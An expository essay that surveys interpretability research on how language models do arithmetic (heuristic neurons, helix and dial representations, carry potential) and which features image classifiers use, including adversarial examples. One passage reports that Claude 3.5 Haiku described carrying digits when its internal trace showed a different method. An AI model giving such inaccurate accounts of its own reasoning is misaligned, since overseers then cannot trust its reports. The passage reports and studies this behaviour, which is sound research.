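A change that helps a network learn modular addition can fail on tasks without this structure. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the late jump for modular addition and multiplication by fixing the length of the network's internal vectors, so that only their direction could carry information. Accuracy on the training and test pairs then rose together from the start. With the same change, a network trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two matters, memorised its training examples and never generalised in the time allowed. Large language models can also do clock arithmetic differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds hours, days or months by first computing an ordinary sum in base ten and then converting it to the clock or calendar.

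## How large language models add

Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition even for months and hours, but this doesn't explain how it adds. A language model that answers a sum without writing out any steps might follow the rule taught in school, adding column by column and carrying where necessary. It might instead have memorised the answers. Only about half a million pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, and a network with billions of weights could store that many. Or it might use heuristics, partial rules that each cover some sums and raise the scores of plausible answers.

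These possibilities lead to different mistakes. A model that carries digits should have trouble with sums that involve difficult carries, while a model with a memorised table should fail on sums missing from its training text, whatever their digits. So a good way to test any account of how a model adds is to check whether the account predicts which new sums the model will get wrong, and how.

Language models read and write text in units called tokens. In Llama 3, every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so the model produces the answer to 226 − 68 in one pass. Other models write one digit at a time.

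### Swapping activations between two sums

Most of the evidence comes from a method called activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on another problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaces the output of one part of the network with that part's saved output from the first run. If the answer stays the same, that part probably doesn't help the model tell the two problems apart. If the model becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, the part carries information that the answer depends on.

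In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used this method on Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They measured the effect of a swap by averaging two relative changes. The first is the rise in the other answer's probability, divided by its value before the swap. The second is the fall in the right answer's probability, divided by its value after the swap. If a swap raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and cuts that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the changes are 2 and 1, and the effect is 1.5.

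Researchers looked for the parts of a language model that matter for arithmetic, using 100 problems that the model got right for each of the four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) copy the numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign. Layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. A simple classifier could read the right answer from the activations at that position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

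In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found the same division of labour in another model, GPT-NeoX-20B. They converted the activations after each layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. The right answer appeared as early as layer 26 of 44 for numbers below 100, but began to appear around layers 35 to 40 for larger ones.

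The parts that Nikankin and colleagues found form a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance on one task. To test the circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with their averages over many arithmetic problems. They compared the right answer's score with the highest score of any token. On their faithfulness scale, 0 is the result when all activations are replaced with averages, and 1 is the result when the whole model is intact. The circuit scored 0.96.

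The circuit alone may get fewer than 96% of problems right, because faithfulness measures how high the right answer scores, not whether it scores highest. Suppose the right answer has 60% of the highest score when every part is averaged. A faithfulness of 0.96 then corresponds to about 98% of the highest score, so another token still scores higher. The measure does show that the circuit contains most of what raises the right answer's score, which is enough to justify examining its parts.

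### A bag of heuristics

High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers. A neuron's input weights determine when it is active, and its output weights determine what it adds to the activations that later layers receive. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of numbers, and many of the plots showed simple patterns, such as stripes, bands and grids.

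The researchers defined several types of heuristic from these patterns. A neuron might respond when a number falls in a certain range, when it leaves a certain remainder, when its digits match a pattern, or when the two numbers are equal. Other neurons respond to the same properties of the result. A program compared the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems a heuristic should cover, and counted a match if the overlap exceeded 60%. This matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one heuristic. Some labels may be only roughly right, because the threshold is fairly loose and they chose the types by looking at the plots.

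For example, 226 − 68 = 158 activates a neuron in layer 24 that responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The problem also meets the condition "the first number is even", which depends on only one of the two numbers. Neurons with such conditions often don't raise the score of any particular answer, but provide information for later layers.

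It takes several neurons to pick out 158. Suppose a second neuron boosts all numbers ending in 8 and a third boosts those from 140 to 160. Of the 31 numbers in the first neuron's range, the second neuron also boosts 158, 168 and 178, but 158 is the only number that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It differs from the school rule because nothing is carried from column to column, and from a table of sums because each neuron covers many sums.

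To test whether the model relies on these neurons, they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They say accuracy on the covered problems didn't fall further because some neurons miss problems that their heuristic should cover, and because other heuristics still support the right answer.

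In a second, more demanding test, the researchers used each problem's numbers and correct result to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off neurons belonging to several of them. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. So the labels can be used to predict which neurons the model uses for a given problem.

They are much less useful for predicting the model's ordinary mistakes. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the problems with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, although one would expect a model to fail on problems that few heuristics cover. The neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score in those cases, but measuring this requires running the model on the problem and adding up the neurons' contributions, and by then the model has already answered.

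The heuristics also don't seem to replace an earlier method during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at every stage switching off 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. By contrast, the small networks that learn modular addition memorise the answers first, then replace them with a general procedure.

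### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and about Llama3.1-8B. They first examined how the models represent single numbers. Their formula describes the activations for a number *a* as a weighted combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each T can be pictured as a dial with T marks. The number 17 points to mark 1 on the dial of 2, mark 2 on the dial of 5, mark 7 on the dial of 10 and mark 17 on the dial of 100. As *a* increases, the first term moves along a line while each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle, and combining the line with a circle traces a helix, the shape of a spring.

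To test whether the model uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and replaced the activations for that number with the formula's values for *a*. The replacement raised the score of the right answer for *a* by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. A general-purpose summary with nine components, which assumed no particular shape, raised it by 6.13. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting the helix, the formula no longer raised the score in this way. The unshuffled helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on some other tasks, including whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5.

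"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces the stages of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position. The neurons of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. This is essentially the clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition, with a line added to track the size of the numbers.

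A straight line alone would be too imprecise to account for how well GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line fits GPT-J's representations of the numbers below 100 almost perfectly. But when they added numbers using positions on that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

This account is incomplete because the researchers couldn't isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that should produce the helix for the sum. They did show that this helix appears after the helices for the two numbers. The formula also fits the last position less well in Llama3.1-8B, which they think may use additional methods.

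The helix does help to explain the kind of mistake GPT-J makes. It gets 19.5% of sums of two numbers below 100 wrong. When it answers with a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A calculation with the four dials shows why this might happen. If every dial counts equally and a candidate's score is the sum of its cosines, as in the clock algorithm, the totals are:

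| Candidate answer | Dial of 2 | Dial of 5 | Dial of 10 | Dial of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Off by 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Off by 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| Off by 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Off by 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

An answer that is off by 10 matches the right one on three dials and nearly matches it on the fourth. GPT-J's real scores are less regular, but they still rise and fall with a period of 10. They also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why its answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

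If GPT-J used the school rule and sometimes forgot to carry, its answers would be 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such tendency. The helix account therefore gets the size of the typical mistake right where the school rule fails, although the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the mistakes. It doesn't predict which sums will go wrong.

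### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar combination of exact and approximate information in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's neurons with a larger set of features, each of which responds to a property that people can often name. They then traced which features influenced which others as the model added 36 and 59. They present only examples where this method worked.

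The model reaches the answer by two paths. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92. On the other path, features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and activate a feature for sums that end in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

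The last-digit path works like a small memorised table. It stores sums of single digits, as people do, and applies each entry to every pair of numbers with those last digits. The model doesn't need to carry, because the approximate path estimates the whole sum, which already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

This method can give an answer that is wrong by exactly 10 if its estimate is too far off. For example, an estimate of 88 instead of 92 would lead to 85, the nearest number ending in 5, instead of 95. Lindsey and colleagues traced a correct answer, so their example doesn't test this, but GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. The method would also explain why those mistakes don't depend on carries, since the nearest wrong candidates are 10 away from the right answer whatever the last digits are.

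When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method does give 95, but the trace for this conversation contained the same features as before, so it isn't how the model got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that the model had to learn to add "in its head" without any such text to imitate.

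The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 is from 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model uses the feature to predict that the year ends in 5. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 to a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence for that part of the account, because the new year ends in 8, the digit the single-digit table gives for 9 + 9.

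### Numbers standing in for months

Activation patching also provides the evidence that Llama uses number addition for months. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, saved activations while Llama-3.1-8B worked on "six months after August" and inserted them into ordinary sums. August is the eighth month, so the matching sum is 6 + 8, and the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. It never became more likely to name a month. Conversely, inserting activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months led it to answer "February".

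Llama does represent the months in a circle, but the researchers found that circle only at the word "August" and again in late layers, after the addition. At layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs, they found circular representations of ordinary numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A researcher who had stopped at the circle of months would have wrongly concluded that Llama adds six months by going halfway round it.

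Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 6 + 8. On the dial of 2, both numbers are at 0, so their sum is at 0. On the dial of 5, 6 is at 1 and 8 is at 3, so their sum is at 4. On the dial of 10, adding 8 to 6 goes past the top and stops at 4. These are the positions of 14 on the three dials.

In layer 18, most of this computation happens in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form one group for each dial, and each group's contributions add up to an arrow that points to the right position. Two of the neurons handle only whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off those two moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

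Each of these neurons multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum mainly for the starting point and the other for the number to add. The clock algorithm needs products of this kind, so these neurons may perform the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J. But for ordinary addition, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both sums, so the match isn't exact.

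The account also helps locate mistakes. Llama answers 82% of questions about months correctly when the number to add is at most 12, and most of its errors occur when the answer goes past December. With larger numbers, it often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October". When the researchers moved the activations from such failed questions into an ordinary sum, the model gave the correct total (30 for this question) 63% of the time. So in many cases the addition had worked, and the mistake came from converting the total into a month. The researchers didn't work out how the model makes this conversion. They also had to make the dials about ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the network also contribute.

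### Sums in symbols, words and code

If these neurons implement general rules for arithmetic, they should work the same way however the problem is phrased. But the models' accuracy varies with the phrasing. Llama-3-8B correctly solved 97% of a set of multiplications written as Python code, 75% in ordinary symbols and 65% as word problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for the most important neurons in three Llama 3 models, separately for each format.

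Some neurons appeared in all three lists, and the overlap was greatest among roughly the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all of the right answer's advantage for addition and subtraction. Removing them destroyed that advantage, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activity in the same circuit. But most of the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already readable, so copying them may supply the finished answer. The experiment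 therefore shows that the formats share a way of representing the answer, but not what went wrong earlier in the computation.

The heuristics are less stable across formats than the neurons. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication. Many neurons have several heuristic labels, and these overlapped across formats much more than chance would produce. Still, a neuron's full set of labels on problems in symbols is not a reliable guide to its full set on word problems.

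### The pressure to carry

Adding more than two numbers at once is much harder. In tests by Baeumel and colleagues, GPT-NeoX-20B solved at most 12% of problems with three numbers. Models that write their answers digit by digit have another difficulty because they start on the left. A person adding on paper works from the right and has each carry before needing it, but a model that writes the hundreds digit first needs the carry from the tens before it has written the tens digit.

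Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which has a separate token for each digit, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. If r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on, the carry potential is

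Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

The model needs the carry from the tens to write the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136. The tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 6.

Rounding Φ down always gives the right carry when the arithmetic is exact. Wen and colleagues assume that the model's estimate of Φ contains normally distributed random noise, so the carry is wrong whenever the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. A plot of the error rate against Φ should therefore show a row of U-shaped curves, with errors common near whole numbers and very rare halfway between them.

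The measured error rates had this shape, and the formula accounted for 80% of their variation with a noise level of 0.05. At that level, a sum with Φ = 1.51 should almost never go wrong. If we change 136 to 183 in the example, Φ becomes 1.98, and the formula gives a 34% chance that the model carries 2 instead of 1 and begins the answer with 7 instead of 6. At Φ = 1.90 the chance is only about 2%. The noise level comes from ten-digit numbers, so the real risk for such a short sum is probably lower.

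This account predicts mistakes better than the others here. Anyone can calculate Φ from the digits of a new sum before running the model and say which digits of the answer are at risk and whether they are likely to be too high or too low. The researchers chose the noise level to fit the same sums, but it is a single number, and no value of it would produce the bathtub shape if the errors didn't depend on the distance to a whole number.

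Experiments on the activations also support the account. In the last layer, cases with the same column total lie along a path, in order of their carry potential. Pushing the activations along this path changed the digit, and cases that had ended up on the wrong side of a boundary needed a smaller push than stable ones. The researchers also trained simple programs to read the column total and the carry potential from the activations, and used them to recompute the digits. This method got 96.0% of the digits right when it was given the true carry, and 90.5% when it was given the true column total instead. So most of the mistakes come from the carry, as the model's own errors suggest. This evidence comes mostly from the last layer and doesn't show which neurons calculate the carry potential.

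### One method under several descriptions

Some of these accounts describe the same thing in different terms. A neuron that responds to multiples of five implements a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms and belongs to the dial of 5 in Goodfire's. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 uses information about size, which the helix stores on its line and largest dial. Claude's two paths, one for approximate size and one for the last digit, also fit these accounts.

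The carry potential is also consistent with the finding that GPT-J's mistakes don't depend on carries. GPT-J produces a whole number at once, whereas Qwen3-4B must determine a carry for each digit. Both models seem to combine an approximate quantity with an exact one, and make mistakes when the approximation is too far off.

The one real disagreement is over whether the heuristics are related. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as unrelated, and think that circular representations are only part of the mechanism. For addition, the evidence from Llama's layer 18 counts against the first claim. The neurons for each dial work together, and the dials complement each other as the frequencies do in the clock algorithm. For multiplication and division, which the helix explains less well, a loose collection of heuristics is still the better description.

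Whether a bag of heuristics explains a model's answer depends on what we want explained. Each heuristic is a general rule, because it covers many sums and we know which changes to the numbers make it stop applying. The heuristics also explain why removing certain neurons harms some sums and not others. But many of them concern the result. Among the addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three formats, the most common heuristics concerned the result's digits, remainder or range. Saying that the model favours 158 because a neuron detects results between 150 and 180 does not explain how the network computed that the result was in that range. The dials provide part of the missing explanation, because the positions of two numbers on the dial of 10 determine the last digit of their sum.

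The heuristics also don't determine the final answer without further computation. Suppose Llama answers 226 − 68 with 168 instead of 158. At least as many heuristics may be active as for a correct answer, and the only way to find out why Llama gave 168 is to add up the contributions of thousands of neurons. That sum describes how Llama reached its answer in the same sense that the five rows of a long multiplication describe how to reach the product.

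## Why image classifiers rely on features people have no words for

In arithmetic, people know at least one rule that gives the right answers, and researchers can compare a network with it. A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, and nobody has ever stated a rule for which lists are pictures of cats, although small children pick out cats easily. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every number, but the picture still shows a cat.

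### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that a person can recognise a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. He added that police can often get at this knowledge by having a witness who can't describe a face pick out the matching nose and mouth from a collection of pictures.

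The reasons people give for their judgements can be wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the process behind a judgement and offer a plausible reason instead. Claude's statement that it had carried the 1 was mistaken in a similar way.

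A judgement can be reliable even when no person could state a rule for it. People respond to much the same features as each other, which partly makes up for the missing rule. Anyone can predict, for example, that other people will call a cat with green fur a cat. Predicting what a classifier will call it requires knowing which features the classifier responds to, and experiments since 2018 have found that these are often not the ones people use.

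### Adding up small patches

One difference is that a network can recognise an object without using the arrangement of its parts. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes networks called BagNets that cannot use this arrangement. A BagNet divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into small overlapping squares, for example 33 pixels wide, and scores each square separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It then averages each category's scores over all the squares and picks the category with the highest average. Rearranging the squares would not change the averages.

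With 33-pixel squares, the BagNet's five highest-scoring categories included the right one for 87.6% of photographs. With 17-pixel squares, they included it for 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the leading network of 2012.

People can easily trace a BagNet's answer to the squares of the image that produced it, and Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets where people would accept some loss of accuracy for a model they can follow. The strongest evidence for a tench, a large fish, was often a square showing fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold their catch up for the camera. From this general rule, we can predict that a tench in an aquarium should get a lower score and that a hand holding something else on a riverbank may get a high one. In another case, a BagNet classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the edges of some sliced cucumber.

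Brendel and Bethge think most decisions depend on many weak local patterns. A full account of such a decision is a long list of small contributions, much like the list of heuristics Llama uses for a single sum.

Some ordinary networks behaved similarly to BagNets. VGG-16, a widely used network, correctly classified 90.1% of normal photographs and 79.4% after a program had scrambled them into textures that people found very hard to recognise. Hiding several separate parts of a photograph at once also changed VGG-16's scores by about the sum of the changes from hiding each part alone. In a BagNet these effects add up exactly, so five loose wheels can count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. The parts interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks.

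Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, tested newer networks and 20 people on photographs cut into square tiles and shuffled. With nine tiles, a traditionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy and people kept 96.5% of theirs, so even people hardly need the overall arrangement to recognize photographs like these. With 36 tiles, people kept 76%, the same ResNet-50 kept 28%, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%.

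Shuffling the 36 tiles also breaks up most small patches. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2.4% of all possible 33-pixel squares lie entirely inside one tile. The older network could therefore have relied on small patches and still dropped to 28%. The BagNet results show that adding up local evidence is enough to do well on ImageNet, but it is harder to determine how far a particular network relies on this method for intact photographs.

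### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested people and four networks on 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures from 16 categories, using a program that repaints one picture in the style of another.

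Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with only 22.1% of ResNet-50's. For the other three networks, the share was between 17% and 43%.

The preference for texture came from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. The repainted pictures were also much harder to recognise from small patches. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares scored 70% on ordinary ImageNet but 10% on the repainted version, while ResNet-50 fell from 92.9% to 79%. Training on ordinary photographs doesn't force a network to learn whole shapes, because it can do well without them.

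People have a word for texture, so if a network does rely on texture more than shape, we can explain many of its mistakes with the short rule that it labels objects by their texture. This rule also predicts that the network will label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. But researchers now dispute how much the experiment with such images shows about networks' reliance on texture.

Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that many of the pictures show neither object clearly. When they let networks choose from all their categories, the networks on average named the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of the answers matched neither. When they limited the choice to preselected categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Shape therefore made up about 16% of the answers that matched either shape or texture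 in the first test and 40% in the second, with the same pictures and networks. This share also doesn't measure how often a network recognises either one. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

Burgert and colleagues also object that the repainting put the texture across the background as well as the object, and carried over pieces of outline along with the surface. They add that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. After they smoothed away texture but kept the edges, the traditionally trained ResNet-50 retained 80% of its accuracy. Shuffling 36 tiles had reduced accuracy far more, so they concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. Their test also has weaknesses,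 because cutting a picture into tiles adds false edges and smoothing doesn't remove texture completely.

Both groups found that older networks depend heavily on small-scale patterns. They disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and mostly about what to call these patterns. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture full of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. A piece of contour that recurs across a picture also has something of both shape and texture. People use these two words to sort what they see, and a network's features need not fit neatly into either category.

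Networks also differ in the features they rely on. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for aerial and satellite images more on texture. The network whose results were closest to people's was a version of CLIP, which was trained on pictures paired with captions. It kept 95% of its accuracy without texture and 76% with 36 shuffled tiles, compared with 98% and 76% for people. This suggests that training on human descriptions brings a network's features closer to human ones, although CLIP's training also differed in other ways.

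### Training on labels that look wrong

Some predictive features are invisible to people. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, images with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. A program finds them by using the classifier's weights to calculate which slight change to each pixel raises the wrong category's score. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often add real evidence for the wrong category, in a form that people can't see. Many researchers had previously treated the wrong answers as flaws in the networks.

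Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Take each training image, for example a dog, and change it imperceptibly until the classifier labels it "cat".
3. Put the changed image in a new training set with the label "cat". To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new classifier on this set only, then test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

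If the imperceptible changes were meaningless, the new classifier should have learned nothing useful about ordinary cats. In one version of the experiment the researchers chose the wrong label at random. In the other they always replaced a category with the same other category, so that all dogs, for example, became cats. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and a simplified version of ImageNet. The new classifiers labelled these percentages of ordinary test photographs correctly:

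| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, consistently wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising because a classifier that learned from what people can see in those images would call dogs cats and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The classifiers got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%, so they must have learned something from the invisible changes that also holds for ordinary photographs.

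Ilyas and colleagues define these features for a task with two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, which means that f(x) is higher on average for images labelled +1 than for those labelled −1. It is robust if the average of y·f(x) stays positive even after the worst permitted small change to every image. Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

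A feature can help a classifier even when people can't see it. For example, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number is higher by 0.02 in one category and lower by 0.02 in the other, with random variation of typical size 1. Guessing the category from one number would be right 50.8% of the time, and no one looking at the picture would notice the shift. But the sum of all 3,072 numbers gives the right category 87% of the time, because the shifts add up to 61 while the random variation mostly cancels. If someone then shifts every number by 0.04 toward the other category, the sum gives the right category only 13% of the time.

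The rule in this example is short because it only involves adding up the numbers. If the shift raised some numbers and lowered others with no pattern, the rule would also have to include the direction for each of the 3,072 numbers. People could write down that list and check that it works, but they wouldn't recognise anything in it.

### Features or flaws

Other researchers soon repeated the experiment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on it and reports several successful replications and no failed ones. One commenter, Gabriel Goh, checked whether the images with random labels contained any visible evidence for their new labels. He found a small effect in that version and none in the version with consistently wrong labels. Eric Wallace showed that a new classifier can also learn from an earlier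 classifier's ordinary mistakes, so this kind of learning doesn't depend on adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues took this as another case of learning from data that look meaningless to people.

In the most important comment, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten others trained for the same task. They fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for examples made in the usual way. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment, a classifier trained on his examples got only 2.5% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on the usual kind. So some adversarial examples exploit a flaw in one network and contain nothing that another network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. Their argument requires only that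 useful invisible features exist.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether the invisible features should count as features. Li and colleagues trained networks on images containing only the visible features that an ordinary classifier uses, or only the invisible ones. Some networks learned from labels and others without them, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. In the least favourable kind of training, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with only visible features reached 79% of the accuracy of networks trained on normal images, while those trained on images with only invisible features reached 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that the invisible features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

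This is good evidence that the visible features carry more general information, but the invisible ones can still matter when explaining a prediction. If a classifier trained on labels uses a shortcut, its output depends on that shortcut, even if a network trained in another way would not use it.

The most recent evidence supports both sides of the original dispute. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the mislabelling experiment, then tried to distinguish useful features from flaws. They compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted an adversarial change as using a feature of the data if it also altered the outputs of the other four, and as exploiting a bug if it affected only the attacked network. Very small changes often exploited bugs, while most larger ones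 used features.

The adversarial examples designed not to fool other networks were also fragile. Slightly rotating, cropping or recolouring them returned 86% to the right label, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time under the same changes.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on invisible features, no explanation can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. An explanation that mentions only ears and whiskers, for example, leaves out part of what determined the output. Their argument holds for explanations limited to the concepts people have now, but people might be able to learn new ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that some invisible features may be easier to interpret than they seem, because they respond to small patterns that occur with visible ones.

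### Curves, wheels and windows

Researchers have also found many features inside vision networks that people can name. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI described a family of neurons in the network InceptionV1 that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves facing a certain way, so as the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's activity fell and the next one's rose. They worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors from detectors for lines and smaller curves. In a later paper, they used this account to set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, and these detected curves too.

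The same group found a neuron that responds to cars by combining windows in the upper part of an image with wheels in the lower part. This description explains the neuron's response, because it implies that turning the car upside down should weaken that response. But the group also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and no single word covers all three.

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, was one of the four networks in the elephant-skin experiment, where its answers matched texture rather than shape 69% of the time. So a network can contain detectors for parts that people can name and still give answers that no person would give. Naming some of those parts doesn't show how much an output depends on them.

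### Do models converge on the same concepts?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more optimistic view. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that increasingly capable models converge on a common way of representing the world, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, they measured whether different models place the same items close together. For example, two models agree if one model's activations for a photograph of a cat are most similar to those for a lynx and a tiger, and the other model's activations for the cat's caption are most similar to those for the lynx and tiger captions.

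*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. Part of this evidence may be a side effect of how similarity is measured. Larger models can get higher scores even when nothing matches, partly because researchers have more layers to choose from. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the items, so that a cat in one model might be paired with a teapot in the other.

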